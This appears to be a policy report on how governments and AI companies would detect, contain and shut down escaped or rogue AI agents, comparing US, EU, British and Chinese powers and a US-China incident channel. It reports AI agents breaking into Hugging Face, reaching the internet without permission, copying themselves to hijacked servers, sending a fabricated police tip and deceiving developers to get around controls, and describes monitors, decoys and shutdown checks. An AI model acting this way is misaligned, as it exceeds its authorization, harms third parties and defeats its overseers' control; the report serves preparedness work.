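Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, links OpenAI's improved score to the Hugging Face attack, after which the company disclosed more about how it isolates misbehaving models. OpenAI therefore got credit for its public response to an accident that a more careful company might have avoided. Guidelight accepts that a company without public documents may still have internal measures, but it scores only what outsiders can verify, so a company with no incidents and an excellent private plan could score badly. OpenAI replied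 that it has, and has used, a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work, limiting its release or taking it offline.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a hostile AI could read a published plan and prepare for it. But companies could disclose who may take a model offline, and under what conditions, without revealing how. A hospital or cloud company that noticed an intrusion would then know whom to call.

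The safety frameworks that AI companies already publish focus on prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, sets thresholds, and commits in advance to particular safeguards for any model that crosses one. Zhang and colleagues compare their interest in these frameworks to an interest in fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A company can follow its framework carefully and still leave its staff without instructions for what to do if an agent turns up on someone else's servers. The thresholds can also change, as when Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the relevant ones in 2026.

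A good containment score is a poor guide to a company's overall safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, but not to Anthropic, which Guidelight had ranked below xAI on containment. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades are the judgments of a review panel.

### How soon developers must report

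Several laws and codes now set deadlines for reporting incidents to a government. The last column of the table uses the growth model with slow removal, in which the number of copies doubles about every 14 days.

| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline | Growth before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 5% |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 11% |
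| New York, from 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 16% |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | 28% |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 112% |

Most of these deadlines would be tolerable against a slowly growing swarm, but much too long for a capable system that had just escaped and was making its first backups.

The deadlines would not help when a developer is slow to notice an incident. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the incident went unnoticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

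Late warnings can also leave victims without evidence. A company that deletes its access logs after 90 days would have had nothing left to examine by the time Google confirmed the breach, so the TechRadar article advises companies to keep these logs for longer.

### The United States

At the federal level, reporting a loss of control is mostly voluntary. In guidance published in October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to share details of incidents and near misses with two government centers. Companies must still report cybersecurity incidents to CISA where existing rules require it.

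The ten practices in this guidance, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, are more specific than anything Guidelight found in public company documents. Developers should let agents connect only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and should plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not. They should have shutdown policies for unexpected behavior, failed controls, and monitoring that stops working or is tampered with. Before restarting, they should preserve the evidence and check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk. Such a check might have helped OpenAI in early July, when its agents got back online within about a day of the tests resuming.

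California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. However, the law as signed counts a loss of control or a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have to report a model that quietly copied itself to a rented server and hurt nobody, although a warning would be most useful at that stage.

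New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties starting January 1, 2027, the date given in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, under which auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compares this with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, whose auditors would also judge whether the framework was adequate. The draft would give the federal center for AI standards $100 million a year, but it would also block state laws on AI development for three years. Supporters think the block is worth accepting to start building federal expertise soon. Opponents point out that states would lose the power to tighten their rules, while Congress has so far passed none of its own.

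None of these laws gives an official a clear power to stop a rogue AI. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that the government had no specific authority to block a model's release and no thresholds for doing so, and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. Informal pressure like this may work on a large company that wants good relations with Washington, but it is less likely to work on a small hosting firm that has never dealt with the White House, or on a company abroad.

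The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a formal power to order a shutdown. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) supports the bill by pointing out that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have committed a felony. That is a good reason to hold someone responsible, but criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also came afterwards, on November 16, four months after the attack, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026). If a company refused to act, officials would probably need a court order, since they have no lawful way to cut a data center's power quickly.

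### The European Union and Britain

The European Union has the clearest power to act against a particular model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

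Legislators designed these powers to regulate products on the market. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting anything, which is sensible when they disagree about testing but slow when a model has escaped. A recall would not stop copies already running on strangers' computers, and it is unclear how much it would achieve against an unreleased model, like the one behind most of the damage in July.

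The Act makes providers of the most capable models report serious incidents without undue delay. The deadlines come from the code of practice, which is voluntary, although companies that don't sign it must show another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories also have to define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when they will reach it, which could give governments time to prepare. The code also makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure a company that fears a lawsuit like California's. But strict EU rules have not made every European developer careful, as Mistral came last among the companies that the Future of Life Institute graded.

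Britain has no law that makes AI developers report a loss of control. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations give cloud companies and operators of essential services, such as power and water, 72 hours to report a serious incident. The government might therefore hear from a victim before it heard from the developer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the best technical knowledge of the developers' models, but it relies on the companies' cooperation to test them and can't order anyone to switch one off.

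Ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The power is broad, but Parliament did not write it with AI in mind, and officials would have to work out during the emergency which companies to give orders to. The proposed amendment on data center shutdowns, which the government has not endorsed, would settle some of this in advance. In 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a study by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone on gaps in the government's handling of this risk. Gruetzemacher lists it among the few works relevant to managing a loss of control.

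### China

On paper, China has connected AI more closely to its ordinary emergency system than the others have. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the response to any emergency into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, and officials have used this system for disasters and epidemics for years. In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply these four phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

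The guidelines suit a company whose chatbot has started producing dangerous answers, but they would be less useful against a copy running on hijacked servers, where no company monitors the inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security, and that preparation for an AI catastrophe remains underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers keep safety frameworks like those of Western companies. Their proposal concerns the first two phases, so it would leave the rescue and recovery phases largely unchanged.

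Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also made a voluntary pledge in December 2024 to test their models before release and throughout their use. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves, but it has not published the results. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI covers loss of control, among other risks. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

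China's general cybersecurity rules may matter more in an emergency. A regulation that took effect in November 2025 gives most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. The Cybersecurity Law also allows the authorities to restrict communications in a region during a major security incident, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. The largest telephone and internet providers are state-owned, so the government could probably impose such restrictions quickly. Chinese officials would still have to recognize a rogue AI and find its copies, and state ownership of the networks does not make either task easier.

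### The channel between Washington and Beijing

If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese power stations, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether the United States was attacking China. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a way to communicate about such incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI" (super intelligence) where the Chinese government writes "AI". The governments also began a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next meeting was due by November.

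Neither statement defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash would count, and who would staff the line in each country. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about the likely threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, suggests that an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July attack would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

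Triolo points out that each government first needs its own companies to report incidents. Reporting to the US federal government is mostly voluntary, so US officials might learn of an escape from the news or from the Chinese government.

A warning would also have to be believable. Suppose that Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. Washington would always report a real accident, but after a deliberate attack it might falsely claim an accident 80% of the time. The message would then lower the probability of an attack only slightly:

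$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{message}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%$$

If Washington also handed over the agents' logs and server addresses, which it would do after only 10% of deliberate attacks, the probability that the attack was deliberate would fall to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a telephone line is not enough. Officials would need to agree in advance on what evidence to exchange. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well they protect sensitive information.

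Progress since September has been slow. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a direct channel to report serious incidents and for exchanges on testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was already operating. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

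Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen soon afterwards. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements included this. The officials' own dialogue was due on November 27, and the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the date. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place.

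Some in China want more than a hotline. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What China and the US will discuss in their November AI dialogue), Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, calls for a shared definition of major risk. It also calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, with consequences for a side that fails to report. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship can support much more than what the leaders agreed in September.

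### Limiting what AI may do before an emergency

Before anything goes wrong, people can also reduce the damage a rogue AI could do. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Apollo Research argues for starting with three conditions outside the model. **Deployment context** is what the AI is for and where it works. **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. **Permissions** are what people have authorized it to do with its affordances.

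Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The context is risky because other machines in the building keep patients alive. If the scheduling computer can reach the network that controls the drug pumps, the agent has an affordance it doesn't need. Its permissions determine whether it may cancel an operation without asking a doctor. The hospital can already disconnect the scheduling computer from the pump network and require a doctor's approval for cancellations, but nobody can yet reliably determine what goals a model has.

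Removing an agent's ability to do something is usually safer than just not giving it permission. In July, OpenAI's agents found a way to reach the internet even though they had no permission to use it. Both measures still help limit how many agents could do serious harm. If a company runs 200 agents that can open cloud accounts, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning hostile in a year, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will. If only 20 agents can open accounts, the chance is about 2%.

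The US guidance likewise recommends that developers give agents only the access their tasks require. TechRadar recommends that companies using agents give each one its own short-lived credentials, which would also make it easier to cut off a single agent in an emergency.

The main objection to restricting agents is that companies buy them to act without supervision, so a firm that limits its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Limits can also fail by mistake, as when a configuration error gave Anthropic's test models internet access. And a hospital's restrictions apply only to its own agents. Someone who downloads a model's weights can give it any affordances they like, and a rogue AI on a hijacked machine could use whatever that machine can reach. Restrictions should make an escape from a careful organization less likely, but governments would still need a response to escapes from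 careless ones.

### The gaps, by task

The table lists what each government could currently use for the five main tasks in a response. Much of it comes from laws written for other emergencies.

| Task | United States | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect** | Voluntary federal reports; duties on large developers in California, and in New York from 2027 | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | Cloud companies and essential services must report; AI developers need not | Network operators must report serious incidents within hours |
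| **Confirm** | Government centers can study what companies choose to share, but there is no agreed threshold | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, though not quickly | AISI has the expertise but depends on companies' cooperation | Four levels of severity, designed mainly for AI services |
| **Order** | No specific power; a kill switch bill and the courts | The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | General emergency powers that don't mention AI | Restrictions on communications in a region, with State Council approval |
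| **Carry out** | Developers and data center operators; no fast, lawful way to cut power | The provider, which can't reach copies on other people's machines | Companies, with no required exercises for an AI shutdown | State-owned network companies can act quickly, but someone must find the copies |
| **Recover** | Voluntary guidance on restarting AI systems safely; unclear plans for a nationwide outage | Reports on corrective measures, but no AI-specific plan for restoring services | General civil emergency planning | A recovery phase in the guidelines, aimed at AI service providers |
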